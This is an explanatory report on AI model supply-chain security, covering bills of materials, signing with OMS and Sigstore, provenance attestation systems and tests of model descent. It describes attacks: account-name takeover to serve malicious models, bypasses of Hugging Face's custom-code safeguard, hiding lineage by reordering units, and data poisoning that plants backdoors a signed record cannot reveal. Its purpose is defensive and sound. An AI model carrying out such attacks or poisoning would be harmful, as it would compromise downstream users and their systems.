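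That was an honest slip in a teaching example. To see what an attacker could do with the score, it helps to ask which fields the generator can fill by itself. The study's results suggest three groups:

- The fields present in nearly every file are ones that the tool can produce itself or derive from the repository: the model's name, type, revision, package URL, supplier and download location.
- The type of tokenizer (61.65 per cent) and the size of its vocabulary (58.99 per cent) probably come from configuration files, where those exist.
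- Licence, datasets, limitations and risks need a person who knows them and writes them down in a form that the tool can read.

Since the first group is nearly automatic, no file scored below 46.6. The best scored 68.7, so careful publishers gained at most about 22 points over careless ones.

The generator would probably have scored the fake Privacy Filter about as highly as the real one, because the copied card would have earned the same points and the automatic fields do not depend on who owns the repository. The AIBOM would have correctly listed Open-OSS as the supplier, but this would not have lowered the score.

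The highest scores are no better as a guide to origin. The 269 files with the highest score mostly described models from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but many described copies that somebody had redistributed or quantised (stored at lower precision to save memory). A file can therefore score highly even if a stranger has changed the model's weights, presumably for good reasons in these cases.

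The list of scored fields also omits two that matter for security, the digest and the parent model, although it includes hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training) and energy consumption. Judging by that list, a file could score 100 without a digest or a parent model. A tool could reliably fill in the digest by computing it from the files. The parent model is harder to fill in reliably, because a program reading the repository usually has to rely on what the publisher says.

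The generator may improve. It moved to OWASP's generative AI security project in December 2025, and OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) lists better field checks, scoring and extraction among the project's aims. Other tools write and sign the AIBOM during training, so they can record datasets and digests as the job uses them.

CycloneDX 2.0 is due in autumn 2026. According to OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, each determination in it will include the evidence, the method, the degree of confidence and the name of whoever made it. A supplier and an independent auditor could then record conflicting determinations in the same document. The insurer would still have to decide whom to believe, but it would know who made each claim.

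### Finding every affected system

Suppose researchers announce that a certain model contains a backdoor. The insurer's head of security tells the board that the company has an inventory, so it can find every affected system. Her conclusion follows only if all of this holds:

- Every model in use has an entry in the inventory.
- The entries name all of a model's ancestors, back to the bad one.
- Every running copy leads back to an entry.

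The second premise fails if someone upstream leaves out a parent model. Suppose the company that supplied the insurer's base model made it by fine-tuning an older model, the one with the backdoor, and never said so. The entry for version 7 correctly names the company's model as its ancestor but lists nothing earlier. A search for the older model finds nothing, even though no one at the insurer has made a mistake and version 7 may have inherited the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues missed undeclared derivatives for the same reason.

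If the base model's entry recorded its ancestors as "unknown", the insurer's search could return version 7 as possibly affected. An empty field is worse, because it could mean either that the model has no parent or that nobody asked whether it has one. CISA lists the explicit identification of unknown information among the major changes in its 2026 guidance.

Even an inventory that records every model's ancestry correctly can miss where copies are in use. Suppose someone in the insurer's complaints department copied the weights of version 5 to a shared drive last year, and a script still loads them every night to sort incoming mail. The inventory's entry for version 5, with its parent and digest, shows that the weights are bad but not that the complaints department is using them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group would have the insurer list the models in each AI system as well as the components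 of each model. Such a list would connect the script to version 5, but someone who copies a model to a shared drive for convenience is unlikely to write one.

Searching the company's disks for files with the same digest would find exact copies but miss quantised ones, because quantising a model changes its weights and therefore its digest.

TechInformed's headline complaint about the CISA baseline, that it has no test for missing components, applies even more to AI. An auditor can compare a list of libraries with the libraries on a machine, but cannot check a list of training datasets the same way, because a weights file does not record which datasets were used to train the model.

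The inventory is still worth having, because when the search finds a system, the insurer can take it out of service that afternoon instead of spending a week asking every team what it runs. The G7 group considers such a list useful for tracking vulnerabilities, but stresses that it is not enough for security until an organisation connects it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and to published warnings. The head of security cannot tell the board that the systems missing from the results are safe until somebody has looked for stray copies and asked the base model's publisher what that model was made from.

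## Hashes and signatures: whether a model is unchanged and who published it

A digest from a trustworthy source lets a user check that her files are byte-for-byte identical to the source's. Security engineers call this integrity. A digital signature adds authenticity by showing who vouched for the files. A backdoored model from a well-known company can have both properties, so neither guarantees that a model is safe.

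### Digests and fixed revisions

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed-length digest. SHA-256, a common choice for models, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a paper on checking models quickly, describes such a function as secure if it is very hard to find two inputs with the same digest, or an input that produces a given digest. An attacker who changes one number in a weights file therefore cannot realistically adjust the rest of the file to restore the old digest.

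The insurer can compute its own digests when it downloads a model and use them to detect any later change, but those digests don't show whether the download was genuine. To check that, the insurer needs the publisher's digests, or at least a precise way to request the version it wants.

A model's name is not precise enough. Every model on Hugging Face sits in a Git repository, which keeps a history of changes. Each saved state, called a commit, has an identifier that Git computes by hashing the contents and history. If the data scientist's code asks for "base-company/base-model", it normally receives whatever the publisher uploaded last. If she adds the identifier of a commit, it receives the version she tested:

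```python
from_pretrained("base-company/base-model", revision="4e1d...")
```

Developers call this pinning a revision. It protects the insurer from unexpected updates and from a change of owner. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed that after a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account's name. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old model's name, and programs that still used that name would load it.

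If the publisher deletes its account, those programs fail until somebody re-registers the name, so users have a chance to notice. They get less warning if the publisher first transfers its models to another account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If the publisher then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirection stops and the same programs load the attacker's model without interruption.

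Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two commercial platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models from Hugging Face whose authors had deleted their accounts. On each platform, they took over an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers, and deployed it. They gained access to the environment running the model, then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim. They told Google in February 2025, and it began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano still considered the general problem unsolved when they published that September.

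Pinning a revision would normally stop this attack, because the attacker's new repository would not contain the old commit. The user still relies on the hub to return the right files for that commit, unless she checks their digests herself. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend scanning important models and then copying them to storage the organisation controls, so that later changes on the hub cannot affect its copies.

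### From a folder of files to one signature

Pinning identifies a version of a model but not the person responsible for it, so a signature is needed to identify that person. The signer creates the signature with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) has the publisher sign a list of the model files' digests. This avoids two problems discussed in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. If it signed the whole model as one block, a small correction to the configuration would mean processing all the weights again.

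Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format and the open-source tool that implements it. The process works like this:

1. The publisher's tool computes a digest of each file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. The tool writes a manifest, which lists the path and digest of every file.
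3. The tool signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. The tool stores the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check it, such as a certificate, in one bundle. This is a separate file, often called model.sig, so the model's own files stay as they were.
5. The user's tool checks that the signature fits the manifest and belongs to the signer she expects.
6. The user's tool computes the digests of the files on her disk and compares them with the manifest. Any difference makes verification fail.

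The publisher can hash several files at once and divide very large files into portions. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, adds that a user can check only the files she needs. This helps when a repository contains the same weights in several formats.

### Signing with a login

A publisher can sign with an ordinary key pair or with a certificate from its own certificate authority. Both methods usually require it to protect a private key for a long time, because anyone who steals the key can sign as the publisher. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login.

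To sign a model, a person logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated training job can prove its identity through the platform that runs it. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that connects this identity to a temporary key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The tool signs the manifest and records the signing in Rekor, a transparency log (a public log that its operator cannot secretly rewrite). The finished bundle includes the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.

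A user can verify the model long after the certificate has expired, because the log entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid. Publishers can also use the log to discover misuse, because a thief who signs a model with an employee's stolen login creates a public entry under that employee's identity.

The log doesn't block a rogue insider from signing models as the company, so Sigstore's claim that this monitoring prevents the release of such models is too strong. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the tool, advises signers to watch the log for their own identity and says that a program to do this was still under development.

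The insurer may not want to announce each internal release in a public log. It can run a private Sigstore service or use its own keys, but it then has to watch its own records for misuse.

### When one configuration file has changed

Suppose the insurer signs version 7 when it approves the model for release, using the identity releases@insurer.example. A week later, someone with access to the registry edits config.json so that the model will load with different settings. Before the serving system loads version 7, it runs the verification tool, which finds the following (the digests are invented and shortened):

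| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest on disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 9f2c... | 9f2c... | Same |
| tokenizer.json | 61be... | 61be... | Same |
| chat_template.jinja | d840... | d840... | Same |
| config.json | a07d... | c35e... | Different |

The signature on the manifest is valid and comes from the expected signer, but one digest differs, so verification fails and the serving system does not load the model. A check of the weights alone would have passed. Red Hat demonstrated the same effect by signing one of IBM's Granite models and then deleting config.json, which made the next verification fail.

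The attacker could try to hide the change by putting the new digest in the manifest, but the old signature would no longer match the manifest. Signing the new manifest with a personal account would produce a valid signature, but the serving system would reject it because it accepts only signatures from the release identity. If the attacker deletes model.sig, the serving system will reject the model only if the insurer has configured it to refuse unsigned models. If the attacker has stolen the release login, the altered model will pass verification, and the log entry will be the only evidence.

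A failed check does not show who changed the file or why. An engineer who corrects a setting and forgets to sign the model again will cause the same failure, and an incomplete download can too. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check before verifying that they have downloaded the actual weights files and that nobody has added, removed or modified anything in the folder. The insurer should expect some of these false alarms, and people who see too many may be tempted to switch the check off.

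### "The signature verifies, so the model is safe to load"

An engineer at the insurer downloads a signed base model, sees "Verification succeeded" and concludes that it is safe to load. Whether she is right depends on who signed the model, what happened to it before signing, which files the manifest covers, and whether the serving system loads the same files she checked.

When verifying a Sigstore signature, the engineer has to enter the expected signer's identity and login provider herself, because the tool has no way to determine whom the insurer meant to trust. If she copies these details from the model card, they may be an impostor's. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed their files with a throwaway account and put its address in the card, and verification against that address would have succeeded.

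Someone checking a model's signature needs to learn the signer's identity from a source an impostor cannot edit. IBM gives the signing address for its Granite models, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, on its own website. NVIDIA's customers download its certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the models, so an attacker who controlled that service could probably replace both. A customer who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate could detect the change by comparing it with the new one.

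The signer may also be someone other than the developer. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* illustrates its "Signed" badge with a page for Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but users have to rely on NVIDIA having checked that they are the files Meta released.

A signature does not show whether an attacker corrupted the training job before the model was signed. Google (2025) assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy and concludes that signing "guarantees that each model user can trust the model". Even with this assumption, the claim goes too far, because a model trained on perfectly secure infrastructure can still learn a backdoor from poisoned data. The Coalition for Secure AI is more careful and says that signing does not inherently guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

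The Coalition recommends signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged models. The Coalition also considers a further signature at publication worthwhile. NVIDIA signs just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging, so its signature cannot expose tampering during those steps.

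A signature covers only the files in the manifest. The OMS tool ignores Git's own files by default, which is reasonable because they are not part of the model. But an attacker can change excluded files without causing verification to fail, so the insurer should make sure that the serving system doesn't read them. The manifest also normally omits libraries such as PyTorch and any code that the model fetches from another repository when it loads.

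Added files are easier to catch, because the tool compares the complete file lists. If the people behind the fake Privacy Filter had copied OpenAI's signature file along with the model, the extra scripts should have made verification fail. This would not have protected anyone who ran the scripts without verifying.

Files in the manifest can also be dangerous. A pickle file can run code whether or not it is signed. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore suggests that an organisation's rules for accepting models may go beyond what a signature certifies, for example by refusing all pickle files.

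**Loading the files that were checked.** A correct check is useless if the program then loads something else. Flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, made this possible. The library has a safeguard that stops a model repository from running its own code without the user's permission. In *FaceHugger*, a report from the security company Zafran, Zaban and Shani (2026) found several ways around it, all of which arose because the library checked for such code at one stage and loaded it at another. In one case, the repository's contents could change in the fraction of a second between the two stages, so the library could approve one version and run code from the next.

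Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the Diffusers library is downloaded roughly seven million times a month. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where the code loads. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), an advisory in a public database of software flaws, users who had pinned a commit were not exposed to the timing problem, because both stages then used the same version. Pinning did not protect against all the flaws, however, because another flaw worked on a repository that never changed.

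Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in Transformers, the Hugging Face library for text models, which the insurer probably uses. After a user had approved a repository's code, the library could in some cases fetch and run a newer version with only a warning.

None of these flaws involved signatures, but a signature check can have the same gap. If the insurer verifies the base model on Monday and loads it from a shared disk on Friday, anyone with access to the disk has four days to change it. The Coalition recommends verifying a model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it. The second check reduces the gap to seconds. Closing it completely requires the program to verify the exact bytes it loads.

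### What it costs to check every time

Verifying a model before each use takes time because the computer has to read and hash all of it. Gan and Ghodsi measured this delay and built a faster alternative called Sentry, which checks the weights after they reach the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs the model.

The largest model in the Sentry tests was GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Hashing it on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Sentry divides the weights into small blocks, hashes many of them at the same time, and combines the results into one digest. In most settings, its best version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU. The largest gain came with SHA3. With SHA-256, Sentry was at most about 30 times as fast on the same GPU, because CPUs have special instructions for that function.

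Signing is fast by comparison, taking about 9 milliseconds once the digest is ready. Memory can be a bigger concern. A simple version of Sentry first copies all the weights into one continuous block, which for GPT2-XL takes another 8.6 gigabytes of GPU memory. The best version reads the weights where they are and needs only 54 megabytes.

Current models are often much larger than GPT2-XL. The Llama model on NVIDIA's page takes up 131 gigabytes, about 15 times as much. If hashing time grows in proportion to size, hashing this model at the slowest measured rate would take between six and seven minutes. That delay hardly matters to the insurer if it restarts its serving system once a week, but it would matter to a service that starts new copies of a model whenever demand rises. The estimate is probably too high, because Gan and Ghodsi's baseline hashes the model in sequence, whereas the OMS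 format allows parallel hashing. For the same reason, Sentry's advantage over a well-configured OMS tool may be smaller than reported.

Sentry hashes the weights where the model will use them, which nearly closes the gap between checking and loading them. It does not hash config.json, so the insurer would still need the ordinary check to catch the change in the example above. The publisher would also have to sign with a compatible method, because digests of weights in memory differ from digests of files. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machines doing the signing and verifying are secure. An attacker who controls the serving system could skip the check.

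### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major model hub to do this. Customers can look for the badge, or download the signature and certificate and verify the model themselves. NVIDIA also recommends checking the digest of the verification tool, because an attacker could publish a fake one under a similar name.

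Kaggle, Google's model hub, has tried a more automatic approach. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a system in which authors upload models as usual, and the hub signs each one under the uploader's Kaggle identity and displays the result. OpenSSF counts Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS but also calls the system a prototype and an experiment, so Kaggle is weaker evidence of everyday use than NVIDIA's catalogue.

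Signing at upload spares authors any extra work, which probably matters a great deal for adoption. However, the signature shows only who uploaded the model, which may have changed between training and upload. Users must also judge whether to trust the named signer. OpenSSF suggests that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account. Yet a similar system on Hugging Face could have correctly marked the fake Privacy Filter as signed by Open-OSS, which would have reassured anyone who looked only at the badge. If a hub lets people re-register deleted names, the new owner might also be able to sign under the old name, unless the hub's identities include something that it never reuses.

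Some publishers on Hugging Face add OMS signatures themselves. IBM signs its Granite models, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter comes with a signature file. To check a signature, a visitor has to notice the file, install the model-signing tool and find out which identity to expect. In April 2025, Red Hat said it hoped for seamless integration with Hugging Face in the future. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the tool's first stable release the same month, although its package information still labelled it "Alpha" in October.

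The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of maturity in model signing. At the basic level, a signature connects a model's files to whoever signed them. At the second level, signatures also connect a model to the models and other components it depends on. At the highest level, publishers sign detailed statements about how they trained and tested a model, and software checks these statements against an organisation's rules. The software could, for example, reject a model trained on data the organisation does not trust.

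NVIDIA's signatures, as the company describes them, are at the basic level, and so is the insurer's signature on version 7. Fine-tuning changed the weights, so the base company's signature no longer matches them. The insurer's signature shows that it approved the new files but doesn't link them to the base model.

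## Provenance and lineage: how a model was made and what it was made from

A model's provenance is the full history of how it was made, covering the data, code, parent models, computing environment and people involved. Its lineage is the part of that history that links it to the models it came from and those others made from it.

A model can pass every check on its files and still have no known history. Suppose the insurer's data scientist downloads a base model, verifies the publisher's signature and finds that every file matches. The model card names no datasets or parent model, and the publisher doesn't answer her emails. She knows she has exactly the files the publisher released, but not whether the publisher trained the model from scratch, fine-tuned somebody else's or bought it from a contractor.

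Repeating the training can't recover a lost record of how a model was made. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a developer who has lost the build log of an ordinary program can in principle run the build again and get a new one. A training run never repeats exactly, so the record kept at the time is the only authoritative account of it.

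### Signed statements and how far to believe them

Software engineers already have a format for such records. in-toto is an open-source framework in which each step of a supply chain produces an attestation, a signed statement about particular files. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives the statement four fields. For version 7 of the insurer's model it might look like this, with invented contents and shortened values:

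```json
{
  "_type": "...",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "claims-reader-7/model.safetensors",
      "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "...",
  "predicate": {
    "platform": "insurer-training-service",
    "code": "train.py, commit 77ab...",
    "inputs": [
      { "name": "base-company/base-model", "revision": "4e1d..." },
      { "name": "claims-letters-march", "sha256": "b3c8..." }
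    ]
  }
}
```

The first field identifies the version of the format. The "subject" lists the files the statement covers and identifies them by digest. The "predicate" is the claim, here a description of the training run. Programs use the "predicateType" to determine what kind of claim to expect, because the format can also hold others, such as vulnerability scan results.

Anyone with a key can sign a false statement, so it matters who produced it and how. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that grades this. The levels in SLSA's *Build* track are:

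| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly incomplete and unsigned | Honest mistakes |
| L2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record itself | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hardened platform, where runs cannot influence each other and the build's own steps cannot reach the signing key | Tampering during the build |

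If the data scientist fine-tunes version 7 on her own laptop and a script records what it did, the insurer has L1 at best, and SLSA describes L1 records as trivial to forge. At L2, she submits the job to a shared training service that signs the record, so she would have to attack the service to forge one, though this may be easy. At L3, her training script runs on the service but cannot read the service's signing key, so even malicious code in the script cannot sign a false record.

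In October 2023, Google proposed using SLSA for models. According to the description of a talk at an event run by OpenSSF (2026), SLSA, in-toto and software bills of materials still do not cover models. The speakers propose combining existing tools, with one recording lineage, another checking the training environment, and SLSA with Sigstore covering the finished files.

### Why training is harder to check than a build

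The main parts of a software record carry over easily to training. A platform can hash and sign a training run's inputs, code, environment and outputs. Reproducibility, the strongest check on a software build, does not carry over. A reproducible build produces a bit-for-bit identical file from the same source code and build environment, so an outsider can rebuild a program, compare digests and detect tampering with the original build.

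Training the same model twice usually gives different weights, even on the same machines. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. A computer that kept three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it would round 1,004 down each time, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. A graphics processor does thousands of additions at once, in an order that varies between runs. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that these differences compound over millions of training steps.

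If the insurer repeated a supplier's training run and got a different digest, it would learn nothing, since repeating an honest run would also give a different digest. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable training of AI models* calls this a "huge security hole" in AI bills of materials compared with those for software.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest taking only the training step on trust. Several steps around it, such as cleaning the data, converting file formats and quantising the weights, typically give the same output every time, so an outsider can repeat them and compare digests. They also mention checking whether a repeated training run falls within the expected range of results, but no one has yet made that work for the largest models.

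Merging and distillation also complicate a model's lineage. Merging combines the weights of several trained models, for example by averaging them, without further training, so the merged model has all of them as parents. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, so the student depends on both the teacher and the data used for the imitation.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA can represent only steps with one parent and a repeatable result. This seems too strong a criticism of the in-toto format, because at least one system described below already uses it to list a dataset and a base model as inputs to the same training run. They argue more convincingly that companies have not agreed on what each of them should attest, and that many have reasons to attest as little as possible, including trade secrets, data licences that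 forbid disclosure and fear of lawsuits.

### Atlas: a signed record at every stage

Atlas, a prototype from Intel Labs, tries to cover a model's whole life, from data preparation to deployment. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) assume that the cloud company running the training, the model hub and even the model's producer may be dishonest, but they trust whoever runs the transparency log, whoever verifies the records and the model's users.

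The system relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a computer where a program runs in isolation, so that even the machine's operating system cannot interfere with it. The processor can also sign a statement of which software is running there. Atlas uses Intel's version for whole virtual machines, called TDX. A small program, the attestation client, runs beside each job and does the following:

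1. It hashes every input, such as a dataset or a base model, and asks a verification service whether the input's own records are in order.
2. It checks the hardware, firmware and software of the TEE before the job starts.
3. It watches the job. During data processing it records changes to the dataset, and during training it records changes to the weights, settings and configuration.
4. It hashes every output, puts these digests in a record with everything else it has collected, and signs the record with a key generated in the TEE.
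5. It includes in the new record the hash of each input's earlier record, so that the records form a chain.
6. It submits the record to a transparency log, a modified version of Sigstore's Rekor.

Atlas treats evaluation and deployment the same way, as further jobs with inputs and outputs. The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes whose top hash changes if anyone alters an entry. The log also holds the known-good digests of models and system components.

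A verifier first checks whether the expected parties signed the records and whether the files match their known good digests. It then uses the TEE's attestations to check whether the recorded job ran as expected. Finally, it follows the chain back through earlier records, as far as its own rules require. If the base company had used Atlas and somebody later changed its record to hide an unlicensed dataset, the hash stored in version 7's record would no longer match, and the verifier would detect the change.

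But the chain goes back only to the first job that used Atlas. If the base company trained its model without Atlas, the insurer gets a detailed record of its own fine-tuning and only a digest for the base model. Spoczynski and colleagues expect their log to expose dependencies that a producer fails to declare, but it can do so only for jobs run under Atlas. A producer could train a model elsewhere and bring in the finished weights as an input.

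Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time in two case studies, one fine-tuning the language model BERT and the other a model for ranking search results. Eight per cent of a one-week run is about 13 hours. Most of the extra time in the BERT study went on writing the records. Reusing earlier results cut verification time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary and give no detailed measurements, so the 8 per cent figure is weak evidence of the overhead for large models.

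Atlas also does not fully attest what happens on graphics processors, where most training takes place, although it protects the data on its way to them. A newer system, *PAL*M* (2026), extends attestation to Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor with its own protected mode.

### Three simpler designs

AIBoMGen, from Ghent University, needs no special hardware because the training service is trusted to record how the model was made. The user uploads a dataset, a model and some settings. The service trains the model in a locked-down container (an isolated software environment), hashes everything, and issues a signed in-toto record and an AIBOM in CycloneDX format. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) found in *AIBoMGen* that writing the record took about 0.4 seconds, however long the training lasted. That was 3 per cent of a 13-second run and less than 0.2 per cent of a run of nearly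 four minutes.

Users cannot run their own code, because it might falsify the record. The prototype offers only TensorFlow jobs that sort or predict from tables and images, so the insurer could not use it to fine-tune a language model. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a consumer protection agency could back such a service. The service would then be a neutral third party, but also a single point of failure, since the prototype signs everything with one key.

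Laminator starts from the model card and makes some of its claims checkable. A short program called a measurer runs in a TEE, computes a property of a model or dataset, and has the hardware sign the result. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, write the output of a training run roughly as

M, Sign('PoT', h(M), h(M_ar), h(D), h(T))

where M is the trained model, M_ar its architecture, D the training data, T the training settings and h a hash function. "PoT" stands for proof of training. Other measurers attest a model's accuracy on a given test set, or the proportion of women in the training data, without revealing the data. This would let the insurer check a supplier's accuracy claim even if the supplier refused to hand over its test set.

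Duddu and colleagues found that hashing and signing added at most 0.32 per cent to training. Their baseline already ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE), so the figure excludes the overhead of the TEE itself. They trained without a graphics processor, and their largest model had under 15 million parameters. A smaller model, with about two million, took 59 hours to train.

The fourth system, Mithril Security's AICert, uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores and signs hashes. As the machine starts, the TPM records each layer of software. According to the company's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, AICert then adds the hashes of the base model and other inputs, runs a fine-tuning job, and adds the hashes of the results. The user has to compare the input and output hashes with known values by hand, because AICert cannot determine which data she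 expected.

| System | What it attests | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Each step from data preparation to deployment, linked in a chain | The TEE, the log's operator and the verifier |
| AIBoMGen | One training run on its own service | The service, its signing key and its login provider |
| Laminator | Training, accuracy, properties of the data, and single outputs | The TEE's manufacturer, and whoever certifies the measurers and datasets |
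| AICert | One fine-tuning run, including the machine's software | The cloud provider and AICert's own code |

All four shift trust to a different party or component. This is worthwhile if the new component is harder to attack or the new party has less reason to lie, and a chip manufacturer probably has less reason to lie about the insurer's base model than the model's seller does. However, researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs, and someone who obtained a signing key this way could produce false records that pass verification. Atlas and Laminator leave this problem to the hardware makers.

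### The insurer's lineage graph

In a lineage graph, points represent artifacts and the lines between them represent processes. The insurer's graph starts with two artifacts, the base model at revision 4e1d and the claims letters as they stood in March. The lines from both to version 7 represent the fine-tuning job. Another line runs from version 7 to a compressed copy, which the insurer quantised to fit on the claims handlers' laptops.

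These lines rest on different evidence. The insurer can check the last one by quantising version 7 again, with the same tool and settings, and comparing digests. It cannot check the fine-tuning job this way, so it relies on its own training service's signed record. It has only the base company's description of how the base model was made and what it was made from.

The insurer can trace the graph in both directions. If a claims handler reports that the model on her laptop recommends payment for an absurd letter, the insurer can trace the compressed copy back to version 7, and then to the base model and the letters version 7 was made from. If the base company announces that revision 4e1d was compromised, the insurer can trace forward to find the two models it must replace. If the graph left out the compressed copy, the insurer might replace version 7 on its servers and forget the laptops.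 This is an easy mistake because people tend to call a compressed copy by the original's name, although it sometimes behaves differently.

The graph grows quickly. If the insurer merges version 7 with a model that is good at medical terms, the merged model has two parents, each with its own ancestors, and the insurer has to search both lineages when something goes wrong. Cesarano and Monperrus would also include decisions in the graph, such as the accuracy a candidate had to reach before release, because with a different threshold the insurer might have put version 6 into use instead.

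The software environment is also a large part of the provenance record. For a typical set of 48 open-source projects used to build and run AI systems, Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 software packages and about 392 million lines of code. The projects' dependencies contributed nearly four lines for every line in the projects. This is too much for people to read, so the record has to identify the packages precisely enough for a program to search them.

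In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. They recommended withdrawing the models trained on the dataset where feasible. Nobody could produce a complete list of those models, because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it.

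### When nobody kept a record

For ordinary software, a later rebuild can sometimes replace a missing record, and SLSA allows this at L2. With a trained model, the insurer can ask the publisher, look for a declared base model on the hub, or examine the model itself for signs that it was derived from another. A declared base model is a good starting point, but publishers may not declare one.

A test of descent measures whether two models are more alike than chance would explain, and one kind compares their weights. Two models trained separately normally start from different random numbers, so the weights in matching positions are almost uncorrelated. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. If a suspect model's weights correlate strongly with those of a known model, and unrelated models of the same design show no such correlation, the suspect almost certainly descends from the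 known model or shares an ancestor with it. Quantising makes the weights less precise but preserves most of the correlation. Someone could try to hide the connection by reordering a model's internal units without changing its behaviour, so a careful test has to match up the units before comparing weights.

When the weights are not available, a tester can compare outputs. She gives the suspect model and the known model the same few thousand unfinished sentences and counts how often they choose the same next word. She then compares the known model with others that she knows are unrelated to it. If the unrelated models agree with the known model 45 to 50 per cent of the time and the suspect agrees with it 80 per cent of the time, descent is a good explanation, but not the only one, because models trained on much the same text also tend to agree.

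Merging makes comparisons of both weights and outputs less sensitive. A model that is half version 7 will still resemble version 7, but one that is 5 per cent version 7 may look unrelated, even though it could have inherited something harmful. Comparing weights cannot detect distillation if the student starts from its own random weights or has a different design. Comparing outputs may still reveal the link, since the student learned to imitate the teacher's outputs.

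Even a test with a low error rate can return mostly false matches when run across a whole hub. A test that wrongly links one unrelated model in a thousand would produce about 2,000 false matches on Hugging Face, which has more than two million models. If there were 24 true descendants, the number Nguyen and colleagues found for one flagged text classifier, about 99 per cent of the matches would be false. The same test would be far more useful for the insurer's problem, which is to compare one base model with a handful of likely parents.

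A correct match can show that the base model descends from a certain older model, but not who did the fine-tuning or which data they used. If the insurer can't find out more, it should record the rest as unknown and decide whether that gap is acceptable for this particular use. It may be acceptable for a model that sorts internal mail, but if the model recommends payments, the insurer may do better to start again from a base model with a better-documented history.

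### Poisoned data, faithfully recorded

Suppose the insurer's training service meets SLSA L3, a TEE signs each record, and the compliance officer concludes that version 7 is clean because its training run is attested.

In February, an attacker with access to the claims system added a few hundred letters containing an odd phrase and marked each one as a claim to pay. In March, the training service hashed the full set of letters, ran the approved code, hashed the weights and signed a record. Every entry in the record is true, but version 7 contains a backdoor that it learned from the data the record identifies.

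The builders of these systems mostly acknowledge this. Vandendriessche and colleagues write that poisoned data in a valid format will evade detection. Duddu and colleagues explain that attestation covers the computations done, not their correctness. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* warns that users must examine the code and data separately. The company's announcement, *AICert v1.0*, is less careful and claims that providers can now prove they did not train a model on biased or copyrighted data. A list of digests can support that claim only after somebody has inspected the underlying data.

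Poisoning a model may require little data. Sharif's draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force for chained records of this kind cites research in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of any size. Someone browsing several hundred thousand letters is unlikely to notice 250 malicious ones.

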